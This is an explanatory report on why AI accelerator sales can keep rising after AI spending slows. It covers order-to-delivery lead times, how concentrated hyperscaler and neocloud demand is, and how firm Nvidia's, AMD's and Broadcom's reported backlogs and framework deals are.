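# Why AI chip sales can continue after AI spending slows: order backlogs, lead times and concentrated demand

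## What has to happen between a decision to spend on AI and a chip sale?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for training and running AI models. Nvidia leads the market with its GPUs (graphics processing units), and Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU (tensor processing unit). Most accelerators go into data centres, which are buildings full of servers. The biggest buyers are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. Neoclouds buy a large share of the rest. These are smaller cloud companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, that mainly rent out accelerators.

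Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to 25 October 2026, about double that of a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), in August, its finance chief Colette Kress said she expected the five largest hyperscalers to spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027 on capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as data centres and the chips in them.

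After a decision to spend on AI, somebody has to find a site, connect it to power, order the chips, make them and deliver them. Some of these steps take years, so chip sales can keep rising for a time after buyers have decided to spend less.

### From the budget to the order

A hyperscaler's executives and board first set a budget for the coming year or more. A neocloud usually has to convince lenders too, and Kress told analysts that they typically want a customer's long-term promise to rent the capacity before they finance a data centre. At this stage nobody has bought any chips. Nvidia (2026) warns in its annual report that public announcements of plans to buy its products are often non-binding and may never become committed volumes.

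Next the buyer, or a developer working for it, needs land, electricity and a "shell", the building without its computers. This is the slowest step. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on the August call that companies often have to secure land, power and shell two or three years ahead. Getting extra electricity is a large part of the difficulty. In its annual report, Nvidia calls expanding energy capacity a complex, multi-year process that involves satisfying regulators and building plant.

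In August 2026, Nvidia secured capacity at a campus that SoftBank Energy is developing at Portsmouth, where the first phase should support 4.25 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI. Nvidia estimates its potential revenue from Vera Rubin, its newest system, at about $40 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, the first phase could bring the company about $170 billion, but none of it counts as revenue until equipment starts to ship.

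Buyers generally order accelerators while sites are still being prepared, because the lead time, the wait between order and delivery, can be long. Nvidia began production shipments of Vera Rubin in early August 2026, and by 26 August every major hyperscaler had placed purchase orders for it. That day Nvidia also announced that AWS, Amazon's cloud business, would deploy another two million Nvidia GPUs between that quarter and about July 2028, so the agreement covers deliveries almost two years ahead. How easily a buyer can back out depends on the type of order.

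The order often reaches Nvidia through another company, such as a distributor or a manufacturer that builds servers for the hyperscalers. Many of these companies are in Taiwan. About 76% of the data centre revenue that Nvidia booked from Taiwan-based customers was for end customers in the United States and Europe, according to the *Segment Information* note in its accounts. Nvidia's sales by country therefore don't reliably show who decided to spend the money.

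### From the wafer to the rack

Nvidia owns no chip factories, so it pays foundries, chiefly Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung, to produce wafers, silicon discs that each hold dozens of processor dies. It buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Accelerators need a fast, stacked type called high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging process, CoWoS, joins the memory stacks to the processor die. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet then assemble and test the final products.

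The research group Epoch AI estimates, in the *Methodology* for its data on chip components, that the foundry finishes the wafer about 10 weeks before the accelerator is sold, with a range of 8 to 14 weeks. Testing the wafer and cutting it up then takes one to four weeks. The chip enters packaging about 8 weeks before the sale (6 to 10), and the memory goes in at the same point (8 to 16). These estimates don't include the wafer's time in the foundry, which adds months.

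Ten weeks is short compared with the lead times that buyers and chip makers face. Nvidia has at times faced lead times of more than 12 months from its own suppliers. The foundry's processing time accounts for some of the gap, and much of the rest is waiting for a slot in a full factory. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, argues in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* that hyperscalers would spend even more if they could get the silicon. It finds that the tightest limit has moved from packaging and data centre power to advanced wafers and memory. Power takes longer to arrange, but in 2026 the chip shortage has held back deliveries more. Kress expected supply to remain the bottleneck until at least the end of January 2028.

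Nvidia orders parts and builds finished products before customers order them, based on the demand it expects. In periods of growth, it places non-cancellable orders with suppliers. Its inventory grew from $21.4 billion in January 2026 to $32 billion in July as it prepared to launch Vera Rubin. The steps therefore overlap. In June, a hyperscaler may order an accelerator whose wafer Nvidia reserved the year before, and the building that will house it may still be under construction.

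The chips must then be built into servers and racks, steps that Epoch AI's count of weeks leaves out. Nvidia's main product is now a rack of 72 GPUs that work as a single system, and one missing component can delay the whole rack. The finished racks go to the data centre, where the operator's staff and contractors connect them to power, cooling and the network. If the building is late, the customer may put off taking the equipment, which Nvidia lists among the things that can affect the timing of its revenue.

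### When the sale and the capex enter the books

Nvidia records revenue from a product when control of it passes to the customer. An order adds no revenue when the customer places it, but Nvidia generally doesn't have to wait until someone switches the machine on. An older version of the policy, *Revenue Recognition*, treated delivery as taking place on shipment, provided that title and the risk of loss had passed.

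Chipmakers record revenue soon after goods ship. Nvidia began shipping Vera Rubin in early August, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reported $20 billion of sales from the system in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

For the buyer, the same handover is normally when the equipment becomes an asset and counts as capex. Some capex figures instead measure cash paid during the period, so they include the equipment only once the buyer has paid for it. Nvidia's standard terms call for payment shortly after delivery. Its *Q4FY26 CFO Commentary* put "days sales outstanding", roughly the number of days' worth of sales that customers have yet to pay for, at 51 in January 2026, and the figure had risen to 60 by July. Capex on a cash basis should therefore trail Nvidia's revenue by about two months.

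When a server manufacturer buys the chips, Nvidia can book the sale as soon as the manufacturer takes control of them, but the hyperscaler books capex only when it receives the finished servers, so chip revenue runs slightly ahead of capex. Construction has the opposite effect. Huang put the full cost of a gigawatt of data centre at about $60 billion, of which $40 billion could go to Nvidia, and the buyer pays for much of the remaining third (the building, the power and cooling equipment) before any chips arrive. Total capex can therefore run a little ahead of chip sales while companies are starting many new sites, and a little behind when they stop.

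Both effects are much shorter than the two or three years a site can take. Measured capex and chip revenue move at nearly the same time, so a fall in hyperscalers' reported capex would give little advance notice of a fall in chip sales. The long delay comes earlier, between the plan or order and delivery.

### Four events that go by the name of "slowdown"

Commentators use the word "slowdown" for several events that reach a chip maker's revenue at different times.

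When a company tells investors it will spend less next year than it had planned, or abandons a site before construction begins, chip revenue does not change immediately. If the site was due to open in 2029, the lost chip sales would have come in 2029, and other buyers may have taken the chips by then.

A company may also place fewer new orders without changing its published plans. The chip maker's backlog, the value of orders it has received but not yet delivered, then grows more slowly or shrinks. Outsiders can easily miss this change because revenue is recorded only on delivery, so it continues while the chip maker fills earlier orders.

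Fewer deliveries reduce revenue in the same quarter, but they are weak evidence that demand has fallen, because a memory shortage or an unfinished data center can also cut shipments. Customers may delay purchases when they expect a better chip soon, and Nvidia has seen demand for a current generation drop for this reason.

Finally, buyers may take the same chips and pay later, so the chip maker's revenue holds up while its cash comes in more slowly. This happened to a mild degree at Nvidia in the quarter that ended in July 2026. Revenue reached a record $96.2 billion, and days sales outstanding rose to 60, which at that rate of sales amounts to roughly $63 billion of unpaid bills. Kress attributed the rise to longer payment terms for large purchases, to be delivered over several quarters, by certain customers with investment-grade credit ratings. That explanation is fairly reassuring, but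 days sales outstanding would also rise if customers were running short of money, and nobody can tell the two causes apart from that number alone.

### Slower growth and a falling level

Spending can keep rising even as its growth slows sharply. Suppose that all buyers together spend 100 in the first year, 180 in the second, 225 in the third and 238 in the fourth (invented figures in arbitrary units). Annual growth falls from 80% to 25% to just under 6%, and the amount added each year falls from 80 to 45 to 13. Total spending is still highest in the fourth year, so a chip maker with a constant share of it also has its highest sales that year.

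The chip maker's sales fall only when the level of spending falls. If buyers spent 200 in the fifth year, its sales would fall 16%, even though spending would still be twice what it was at the start. The fourth year can still hurt the company if it ordered parts for much higher sales.

A company reported to be cutting its planned capex may still be spending more each year. Kress's August forecast implies that the five largest hyperscalers will raise their capex by more than 60% in 2027. If they cut the 2027 figure by $300 billion, to $1 trillion, they would drop almost a quarter of their planned spending but still spend 25% more than in 2026.

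### Nvidia's financial year

Growth rates also depend on which periods one compares, and Nvidia's financial year differs from the calendar year. It ends on the last Sunday in January and is named after the calendar year in which it ends. Fiscal 2026 ran from 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026, according to the cover of Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2026). Most of fiscal 2028 therefore falls in 2027.

| Nvidia's label | Dates | Revenue |
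|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 | 27 January 2025 to 25 January 2026 | $216 billion |
| Fiscal 2027, second quarter | 27 April to 26 July 2026 | $96.2 billion |
| Fiscal 2027, third quarter | 27 July to 25 October 2026 | $115.8 billion |
| Fiscal 2027, fourth quarter | 26 October 2026 to 31 January 2027 | $130 billion (forecast) |
| Fiscal 2028 | 1 February 2027 to 30 January 2028 | about 75% above fiscal 2027 (forecast) |

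Both forecasts are from November 2026 and appear in EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). In August, Nvidia had expected growth of about 70% for fiscal 2028.

Nvidia's fiscal 2027 has 53 weeks instead of the usual 52. The extra week falls in the fourth quarter, making it 14 weeks long instead of 13, which distorts comparisons with other quarters. A rise from $115.8 billion to $130 billion is growth of 12%, but revenue per week rises only 4%, from about $8.9 billion to $9.3 billion. In the previous quarter, which had no extra week, revenue grew 20%.

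The extra week then makes the next quarter look weaker. If Nvidia kept selling at the same weekly rate in the 13 weeks from 1 February 2027, it would report about $121 billion, a fall of 7% with no change in demand. The forecast of 75% growth for fiscal 2028 understates growth per week, which would be about 78%, because that year is one week shorter. These figures are approximate because chips ship in large batches, so an extra week may not add exactly one fourteenth of a quarter's sales.

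## How concentrated are the buyers and makers of AI chips?

Concentration among chip makers can lengthen the delay between a spending cut and a fall in chip sales. When a few makers can't keep up with orders, a customer who leaves the queue frees chips for the next in line. Concentration among buyers can shorten the delay. When a few customers place most of the orders and rely on the same lenders and end users, several of them can leave within months of each other.

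### Hyperscalers and everyone else

Hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of the $107.6 billion of data centre products that Nvidia sold in the quarter to 25 October 2026. All other data centre customers bought $47.5 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier. The split comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing. Nvidia labels the non-hyperscale customers "AI Clouds, Industrial, & Enterprise", a group of neoclouds, AI labs, ordinary companies and governments building national computing capacity.

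Nvidia has published the same split for each quarter since early 2024. The hyperscalers' share rose from 48% in the quarter to April 2024 to 69% in late 2025, then fell.

| Quarter ending | Hyperscalers | All other data centre customers | Hyperscalers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | $35.1 billion | $16.1 billion | 69% |
| January 2026 | $42.2 billion | $20.1 billion | 68% |
| April 2026 | $43.1 billion | $32.2 billion | 57% |
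| July 2026 | $48.7 billion | $40.3 billion | 55% |
| October 2026 | $60.1 billion | $47.5 billion | 56% |

In the April quarter, Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers rose by 2%, while its sales to everyone else rose by 60%. Kress told analysts in August that non-hyperscalers would make up roughly half of the data centre business. Estrada (2026), in the *Fortune* newsletter *CFO Daily*, concluded that Nvidia no longer depends solely on the budgets of four or five Big Tech companies.

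That conclusion is correct but incomplete, because the line between hyperscalers and Nvidia's other customers is not clear-cut. During the July quarter, Nvidia moved an unnamed company into the hyperscale group because the company's business model had changed. Hyperscalers also rent from neoclouds, and Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* lists "hyperscalers utilizing AI clouds" among the reasons for growth in the non-hyperscale group. If Microsoft rents GPUs from a neocloud, Nvidia records a sale to the neocloud, but the sale depends on Microsoft's budget. Nvidia doesn't publish the size of this overlap, so the hyperscalers' true share is above 56% by an unknown amount.

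### Direct customers and final buyers

Nvidia also has to disclose any customer that accounts for at least a tenth of its revenue. In the quarter to 26 July 2026, one customer did, at 16%, according to Nvidia's *Quarterly Report on Form 10-Q*. A year earlier two customers did, at 23% and 16%, and over fiscal 2026 the largest customer accounted for 22%, according to Nvidia's *Segment Information* note.

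Nvidia's direct customers are the companies that buy from it. Some are cloud companies or AI labs, but many are distributors and server builders that supply the hyperscalers. When a hyperscaler buys finished racks from a server builder, Nvidia calls the hyperscaler an indirect customer.

A customer listed at 16% could be a manufacturer filling orders for four cloud companies. A hyperscaler that ultimately takes a fifth of Nvidia's output could also be missing from the disclosure, because it buys through three builders that each account for less than 10%.

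In the six months to July, three direct customers accounted for 16%, 15% and 13% of Nvidia's revenue, but only one reached 10% in the July quarter. At least two of the three must therefore have bought much less that quarter than in the April quarter, one of them at least 40% less, even though Nvidia's total revenue rose 18%.

The most likely explanation is that some American buyers took more of their machines through Taiwanese server builders. Between the same two quarters, sales to direct customers headquartered in the United States fell from $63.8 billion to $60.1 billion, while sales to those headquartered in Taiwan more than doubled, from $12 billion to $27 billion. The fall in a large direct customer's purchases was therefore not a sign of weakening demand.

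Direct customers do matter for knowing who owes Nvidia money. Five of them accounted for 70% of its unpaid bills in July, or about $44 billion. In January, three customers accounted for 56%. By October the total owed had reached $81 billion, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026).

### The same labs behind many buyers

The cloud companies rent computing capacity to AI labs, which train models and serve them to the public. A lab rarely relies on only one cloud company. By the end of 2025, OpenAI had signed contracts for computing capacity with Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and CoreWeave, and Anthropic had signed with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Nvidia could therefore sell GPUs to four separate customers and still depend on OpenAI's ability to pay them.

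Neoclouds can depend especially heavily on a single customer. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and Microsoft was then renting much of its capacity to OpenAI.

One final user can account for a huge volume of chips, as at SoftBank Energy's campus in Pike County, Ohio. OpenAI is to lease the whole first stage in nine phases, and Nvidia expects the first phase to be ready in fiscal 2029. Each generation of equipment installed there could bring Nvidia $150 billion to $200 billion in revenue, compared with $216 billion from all its customers in fiscal 2026.

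Labs and AI start-ups get much of their money from investors. Kress said that AI venture funding exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the $265 billion raised in all of 2025, and that roughly 70% of such funding goes to computing. That would be about $280 billion, compared with Nvidia's $72.5 billion of sales to non-hyperscalers over nearly the same six months. The comparison is crude because start-ups spend what they raise over several years and pay much of it to hyperscalers as rent. Still, venture funding is large enough to have paid for a big part of those sales, directly or through neoclouds, so a long pause in fundraising would hurt many of Nvidia's customers at once.

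Kress also offered evidence that customers are earning money of their own, saying that nearly 20 AI companies, including Cursor, Figma and Together AI, now have annualised revenue above $1 billion, up from 13 in the last quarter of 2025. Twenty companies at $1 billion each would earn $20 billion a year, less than half of what non-hyperscalers paid Nvidia in the October quarter alone, though some of the twenty may earn far more. Governments and established businesses are a better hedge because they pay out of taxes or existing sales. Nvidia names both as sources of growth but doesn't publish how much each buys.

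Nvidia's forecast relies heavily on customers other than the hyperscalers. Growth of 75% would take its revenue to about $740 billion in fiscal 2028. Blackwood (2026), in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion*, calculated that data centres made up 93% of sales in the October quarter. If that share holds and non-hyperscalers account for half of data-centre sales, they would have to pay Nvidia about $345 billion, compared with $70 billion in fiscal 2026.

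### The makers and their shared suppliers

Some of Nvidia's biggest customers also design their own chips. Google designs its TPUs with help from Broadcom, an American chip company, and Amazon designs an accelerator called Trainium. Google also buys Nvidia's machines, and Blackwood lists Google Cloud among the first five operators running Vera Rubin racks, along with CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Oracle and Nebius. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, also sells to hyperscalers and labs.

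Market shares are hard to compare because companies don't sell the chips they make for their own use. When Google installs TPUs in its own data centres, the spending appears in Google's capex and in the revenue of suppliers such as Broadcom and TSMC.

Comparing Nvidia's sales to hyperscalers with their budgets gives a rough idea of how much they spend on other things. Nvidia sold them about $152 billion of equipment in the first three quarters of fiscal 2027, and would reach about $220 billion for the year if they make up the same share of its sales in the fourth. That is a little over a quarter of the capex that Kress expected from the five largest in 2026. Huang estimated that Nvidia's share of spending on a data centre filled with its newest systems was two thirds. The gap between these shares includes spending on TPUs and Trainium, but also on ordinary servers and on land and buildings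 that will hold chips only in later years, so it doesn't measure how much Nvidia has lost to rivals.

Competing chip makers share end users. In October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs, and Anthropic agreed to use up to one million of Google's TPUs. If either lab ran short of money, several chip makers would lose business at once.

Even fewer companies supply the chip makers with processor dies and memory. TSMC makes the dies for TPUs, Trainium, AMD's accelerators and most of Nvidia's. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of the high-bandwidth memory. A chip maker that wants more output has to compete with the others for the same wafers and memory.

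Nvidia has responded by booking supply early. Its supply commitments, the purchases it has promised to make from suppliers, rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Insider attributes the latest rise mainly to long-term memory contracts. Nvidia has also signed agreements with Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics for more substrates, the small boards on which finished chips sit.

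When a hyperscaler switches from Nvidia's GPUs to its own chips, Nvidia loses sales, but demand for wafers and memory doesn't fall by much because both kinds of chip depend on the same suppliers.

### How a queue protects sales

Chip makers say customers want more accelerators than the industry can produce. In August, Huang said demand would support growth well above the 70% Nvidia was then forecasting for fiscal 2028, but that "our supply allows us to confidently deliver 70%" (Fortune, 2026). On 1 December, Kress said demand still exceeded supply despite new export controls (EconoTimes, *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return*, 2026).

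Under those conditions, supply limits sales. If a customer cancels, the maker ships the same number of chips to other buyers. Revenue starts to fall only when cancelled orders exceed unfilled demand. Neither Huang nor Kress put a figure on that demand, and customers who fear a shortage may ask for more than they need, so outsiders can't tell how large a customer the maker could lose before its revenue fell.

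In April 2025 the US government began to require a licence for exports to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for Chinese customers to comply with earlier export rules. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge that quarter on H20 stock and purchase obligations. Its total revenue still rose to $44.1 billion, from $39.3 billion the previous quarter, and reached $57 billion two quarters later, because buyers elsewhere bought everything else it could make.

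Nvidia could replace the lost revenue more easily than it could find new buyers for the H20 chips themselves. In the quarter to July 2025 it sold about $650 million of them to a customer outside China, which let it reverse only $180 million of the earlier charge. In the first half of fiscal 2027 it took a smaller charge of $0.4 billion on the H200, an older model for which Chinese demand had fallen after Beijing restricted sales. Standard products of the newest generation are the easiest to redirect to other buyers. A chip designed for one company, such as a TPU or Trainium, would be much harder to sell to anyone else, although its designer can still rent it out through its own cloud.

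### How several buyers can leave together

The H20 buyers left for a reason that didn't apply to anyone else, but a problem with funding or end demand would affect many customers.

Suppose four neoclouds each have a 10% chance of cancelling their orders in a given year. If the four risks are unrelated, the chance that all of them cancel is one in 10,000. If all four rent to the same lab, and would cancel only if that lab stopped paying, the chance is one in ten. The chip maker's average loss is the same in both cases, but with the shared tenant it loses either none of the orders or all four. A queue of similar neoclouds would not replace the lost orders, because those customers would be in the same trouble.

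Lenders can cause the same result even if no lab fails. Nvidia says in its 10-Q that AI clouds and model makers have plenty of demand for computing but currently lack the credit to secure long-term infrastructure contracts and investment-grade financing. If lenders became more cautious, they would probably be more cautious towards the whole group.

Weak credit also makes the queue of waiting buyers a less reliable sign of demand. A company that would buy 100,000 GPUs if it could get financing can be counted as unfilled demand, but until it has the money and a building with power, it can't replace a hyperscaler that stops buying. Nvidia warns that customers may postpone purchases if they lack either. One purpose of its guarantees and investments is to help such customers buy sooner.

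### Which effect is likely to dominate

Why a buyer leaves probably matters more than how large it is. If a company abandons its AI plans after a strategic mistake, or decides to use its own chips, other buyers' demand doesn't fall. In late 2026, Nvidia expects supply to be the bottleneck until at least January 2028, so other waiting buyers should take the chips that company would have bought, unless the amount is very large. Higher interest rates, a disappointing year for the labs' revenue, or a method that lets them do the same work with far fewer chips would reduce many orders at once and leave fewer buyers waiting to replace them.

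The effect on chip sales also depends on which buyers cut back. Hyperscalers have good credit and large profits from other businesses, and Nvidia expects them to keep securing their own sites. If a neocloud loses its financing, a hyperscaler with an empty building can take its chips quickly. Neoclouds would find it much harder to replace $50 billion of orders cut by a hyperscaler.

Hyperscalers also rent capacity to the labs, so if a large lab cut its spending, they would have spare capacity of their own. They could still afford the chips that neoclouds no longer wanted, but they would have less reason to buy them. The queue for chips could then disappear within a few quarters, after which sales would depend on the orders already placed and how firmly buyers had committed to them.

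## How firm are the orders behind a reported backlog?

Chip makers, cloud companies and investors use "backlog" and "visibility" for promises of very different strength, from orders that customers have already paid for to statements that they hope to buy. These promises can be compared by what the buyer would owe if it cancelled or asked for later delivery.

### Five kinds of order, from firmest to loosest

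| Kind of order | If the buyer cancels | If the buyer delays | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid or take-or-pay contract | Loses the prepayment, or still pays for the agreed minimum | Still pays on the agreed dates | Nvidia's promises to pay for capacity at some neoclouds |
| Purchase order | Depends on the terms; at Nvidia, generally nothing | At Nvidia, generally nothing | Hyperscalers' orders for Vera Rubin |
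| Multi-year framework deal | Anything from nothing to a minimum purchase | Usually agrees a new schedule | AWS's two million GPUs |
| Customer's forecast | Nothing | Nothing | The forecasts behind Nvidia's talk of 100% growth |
| Letter of intent | Usually nothing | Usually nothing | Nvidia and OpenAI, September 2025 |

The ranking is only a general guide, because a contract's terms matter more than its name. A framework deal with a large minimum purchase binds the buyer more tightly than a purchase order the buyer can cancel for free.

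Under a take-or-pay contract, the buyer pays for an agreed quantity whether or not it takes delivery. The example in the table is unusual because Nvidia is the buyer. On Nvidia's August call, Kress said the company makes take-or-pay commitments on part of some neoclouds' capacity so that lenders will finance the data centres. These commitments help neoclouds buy chips, but they add to what Nvidia may owe and do not make its customers' orders firmer.

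A purchase order is a formal request for a stated quantity at a stated price. Many suppliers charge a fee for late cancellation, but Nvidia says in its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) that it makes most of its sales through purchase orders, which customers can generally cancel, change or delay "with little notice to us and without penalty". This wording leaves room for stricter contracts, and Nvidia published the report six months before it announced the AWS deal. Companies also write risk warnings broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits. But Nvidia adds that customers have changed their orders in the past. Outside events can also stop an order, as when an export rule ended Nvidia's H20 sales to China in April 2025.

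Apart from any contractual penalty, a hyperscaler that cancels an order gives up its place in the queue. It may wait many months to get that place back while an expensive building stands empty. This deterrent disappears when the shortage ends, so purchase orders are least firm when a chip maker most needs them to hold.

A framework deal sets out roughly what a customer will buy over several years, and the customer then places purchase orders under it. Some of these deals include a minimum purchase, and others fix only prices or priority in the queue. Companies rarely specify in press releases which kind they have signed.

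Customers give suppliers forecasts of what they expect to need. These forecasts aren't binding, but a supplier can check them against past purchases and the sites the customer is building. A letter of intent is signed, but it ranks below a regular customer's forecast because it often describes a project that still lacks money or a site.

Tentative agreements can become firmer. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent for at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI as the capacity came into use. Five months later, the *2026 Annual Report* warned that there was "no assurance" the two would sign an investment and partnership agreement. By August 2026, OpenAI had agreed to lease the first stage of the Ohio campus, and Kress was describing OpenAI's plans as commitments.

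### Remaining performance obligations

Accountants use a narrower measure, "remaining performance obligations" (RPO), which is the value of goods and services that a company has contracted to deliver but has not yet recorded as revenue. Companies that follow US accounting rules report it in the notes to their accounts.

Under accounting rules, remaining performance obligations (RPO) generally include only the part of a contract that the customer cannot end without a substantial penalty. They therefore exclude purchase orders that the customer can cancel for free, as well as forecasts, letters of intent and options to buy more. A company may also leave out contracts that it originally expected to last a year or less, even if the customer cannot cancel them.

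Suppose a chip maker has $100 billion of cancellable purchase orders for the next nine months, a three-year contract for $30 billion that the customer cannot cancel, and $5 billion of multi-year support that customers have paid for in advance. It also has a framework deal under which a customer plans to spend $200 billion but has promised no minimum. The company could tell investors that it has visibility of $335 billion, while its RPO would be $35 billion. (These figures are invented.)

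RPO is therefore a poor guide to a chip maker's next few quarters. It could be small even if every customer intended to take delivery. It is more useful for assessing cloud companies, whose customers often sign contracts for several years. Kress said in August that the cloud industry's backlog exceeded $2 trillion, and she offered it as a reason to expect more spending on data centres. Most of that backlog consists of promises to rent computing capacity, and only some of the rent will pay for chips.

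A customer may be unable to pay even if its contract cannot be canceled. The seller has to judge, when it signs, that it will probably collect the money, but circumstances can change over a five-year contract. Microsoft reported in January 2026 that its commercial remaining performance obligations had reached $625 billion and that about 45% of that came from OpenAI. If OpenAI could not pay, Microsoft would still have a strong legal claim, but it would also have a lot of unused capacity.

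### Where the largest announced orders belong

Several of Nvidia's published outlooks combine different kinds of promises. In November 2025, Kress said the company had visibility of half a trillion dollars in revenue through 2026 from Blackwell, its newest system at the time, and Rubin, Blackwell's successor. PYMNTS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Rejects 'AI Bubble' After Record Q3 Results* attributed the figure to multi-year agreements and expansion plans, which belong on different rows of the table. By August 2026, the outlook had grown to $1 trillion over three years. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, estimated on the August call that Nvidia's new forecast of 70% growth added roughly another $200 billion.

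These totals include sales that Nvidia has already made. At the November forecast of 75% growth, its revenue over fiscal 2026, 2027 and 2028 would be about $1.38 trillion, including gaming and other products that the earlier outlook left out. Nvidia had recorded about $510 billion of that by 25 October 2026, so about $870 billion depends on future deliveries. Of that remainder, $130 billion is forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027, and most of the chips for that quarter are probably finished or in production. The other $740 billion is for fiscal 2028 and must be based on a mix of purchase orders, framework deals and forecasts, in proportions that Nvidia hasn't published.

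AWS's order for two million GPUs is among the firmest of the framework deals. The announcement names one buyer with strong credit, a quantity and a period of eight quarters, with deliveries due to start in the first. Nvidia expects about 1.5 million GPUs to fill the first phase of the Ohio campus, at a cost of roughly $170 billion if all are Vera Rubin systems. At the same price per GPU, AWS's order would be worth more than $200 billion, although any Blackwell systems in the mix would lower the total. Kress said that AWS "is deploying" the GPUs but did not say what it would owe if it stopped halfway.

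OpenAI's plans are larger but less firm. Kress put its "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia equipment, with deployments through 2030. At $40 billion per gigawatt, that would be $480 billion, more than Nvidia expects to earn from all its customers in fiscal 2027. The true figure is probably lower, because some of the capacity may use older systems that cost about $25 billion per gigawatt. "Existing and planned commitments" also covers two rows of the table, and Kress did not say how much of the 12 gigawatts belongs in each. The 4.25 gigawatts in Ohio, which have a site and a lease, look much firmer than the rest of OpenAI's planned capacity.

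Broadcom helps Google and others design their own accelerators. In December 2025, its chief executive, Hock Tan, put its AI backlog at $73 billion, for delivery over the following 18 months. That backlog, with a dollar value and a delivery period, is closer to a set of purchase orders than to Nvidia's outlooks. Tan described Broadcom's agreement with OpenAI for 10 gigawatts of custom chips, by contrast, as an understanding about where the two companies were headed, and he expected little revenue from it in 2026.

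In AMD's largest AI deal, announced in October 2025, OpenAI agreed to deploy 6 gigawatts of AMD's GPUs. AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages, as OpenAI bought more chips and AMD's share price rose. OpenAI would lose its right to the remaining shares if it stopped buying, so the deal uses a reward where another contract might use a penalty. But a collapse in AI spending would probably lower AMD's share price, which would weaken the incentive just when OpenAI was most tempted to stop.

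### Why buyers order more than they need

Customers can also place orders that they already intend to cancel. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang, 1997) explains why. It found that orders tend to vary more the further a company is from the final user, much as a small movement grows along a whip. Babies use nappies at a steady rate, but Procter & Gamble saw distributors' orders for Pampers vary much more than shop sales, and its own orders to suppliers varied even more.

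The paper gives four causes, and all of them can arise when companies buy AI chips.

Companies revise their forecasts when orders change, and long lead times magnify the effect on what they order themselves. Suppose a cloud company installs 10 racks a quarter and waits four quarters for delivery, so it keeps 40 racks on order. If it decides it will need 11 a quarter, it must have 44 on order. That quarter it orders 15 racks, 11 to cover its new rate of use and four to fill the pipeline. A 10% rise in use has produced a 50% rise in orders. If it later goes back to 10 a quarter, it orders only six racks that quarter. A supplier that mistakes 15 a quarter for a lasting rate will build too many.

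Companies also order in batches. A cloud company may sign one large deal for deliveries over two years and then place no big orders for a while, even though it installs machines every week. A jump in quarterly orders may only mean that several customers signed in the same quarter.

Expected price changes shift the timing of orders. Kress said that Nvidia's price increases would take effect in the first quarter of fiscal 2028, which starts in February 2027. Bill Birmingham of the investment firm Rex Financial put the increases at about 15% (Gerut, 2026, *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*). A customer that expects to pay 15% more has a reason to order early, and those orders can look like extra demand.

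The fourth cause, which the paper calls shortage gaming, matters most in 2026. When a supplier can't fill every order, it often gives each customer the same fraction of its order. A buyer that needs 100 units and expects to receive half of what it orders will therefore order 200.

Suppose ten buyers each need 100 chips and the maker can produce only 500. If all ten double their orders, the maker receives orders for 2,000 chips and fills a quarter of each, so every buyer gets 50, the same as if nobody had exaggerated. Next time, the buyers expect to receive a quarter of what they order, so each orders 400, and the backlog grows to 4,000 chips, four times what they need. When the maker raises its output to 1,000, every buyer gets its 100 chips and cancels the rest. Three quarters of the backlog disappears, although the buyers need as many chips as before. Cisco, which makes network equipment,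 discovered in 2001 that many of its orders had been inflated in this way.

Customers can order 200 units to get 100 because they can cancel the excess for free, as Nvidia's usual terms allow. Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang suggest that suppliers charge for cancellations or divide scarce goods according to past purchases, which customers can't inflate. They also suggest telling customers how much the supplier can make. Huang gave a similar reason for publishing Nvidia's first year-ahead forecast, saying he wanted customers, shareholders and suppliers to have the same information. According to the paper, sharing such information works less well when the shortage is real, because customers then know they have to compete.

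### The evidence that the orders are real

The best evidence on how firm the orders are comes from the chips Nvidia has already delivered. Kress said in August that customers were fully using Nvidia's equipment in every cloud it serves, and PYMNTS quoted her as saying in November 2025 that cloud providers "remain sold out". If customers had ordered much more than they needed, some of the machines would be idle. Kress has an interest in reporting strong demand, but a cloud company with many idle GPUs would have to cut its rental prices, which would make them hard to hide for long.

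Customers also install the machines quickly. Hyperscalers put Vera Rubin into production in about a month, half the time the previous system took (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Buyers that were stockpiling chips would have less reason to hurry. In November, Nvidia also reported sales 7% above the $108 billion it had forecast in August for the quarter to 25 October, so customers accepted more equipment than the company had planned to deliver.

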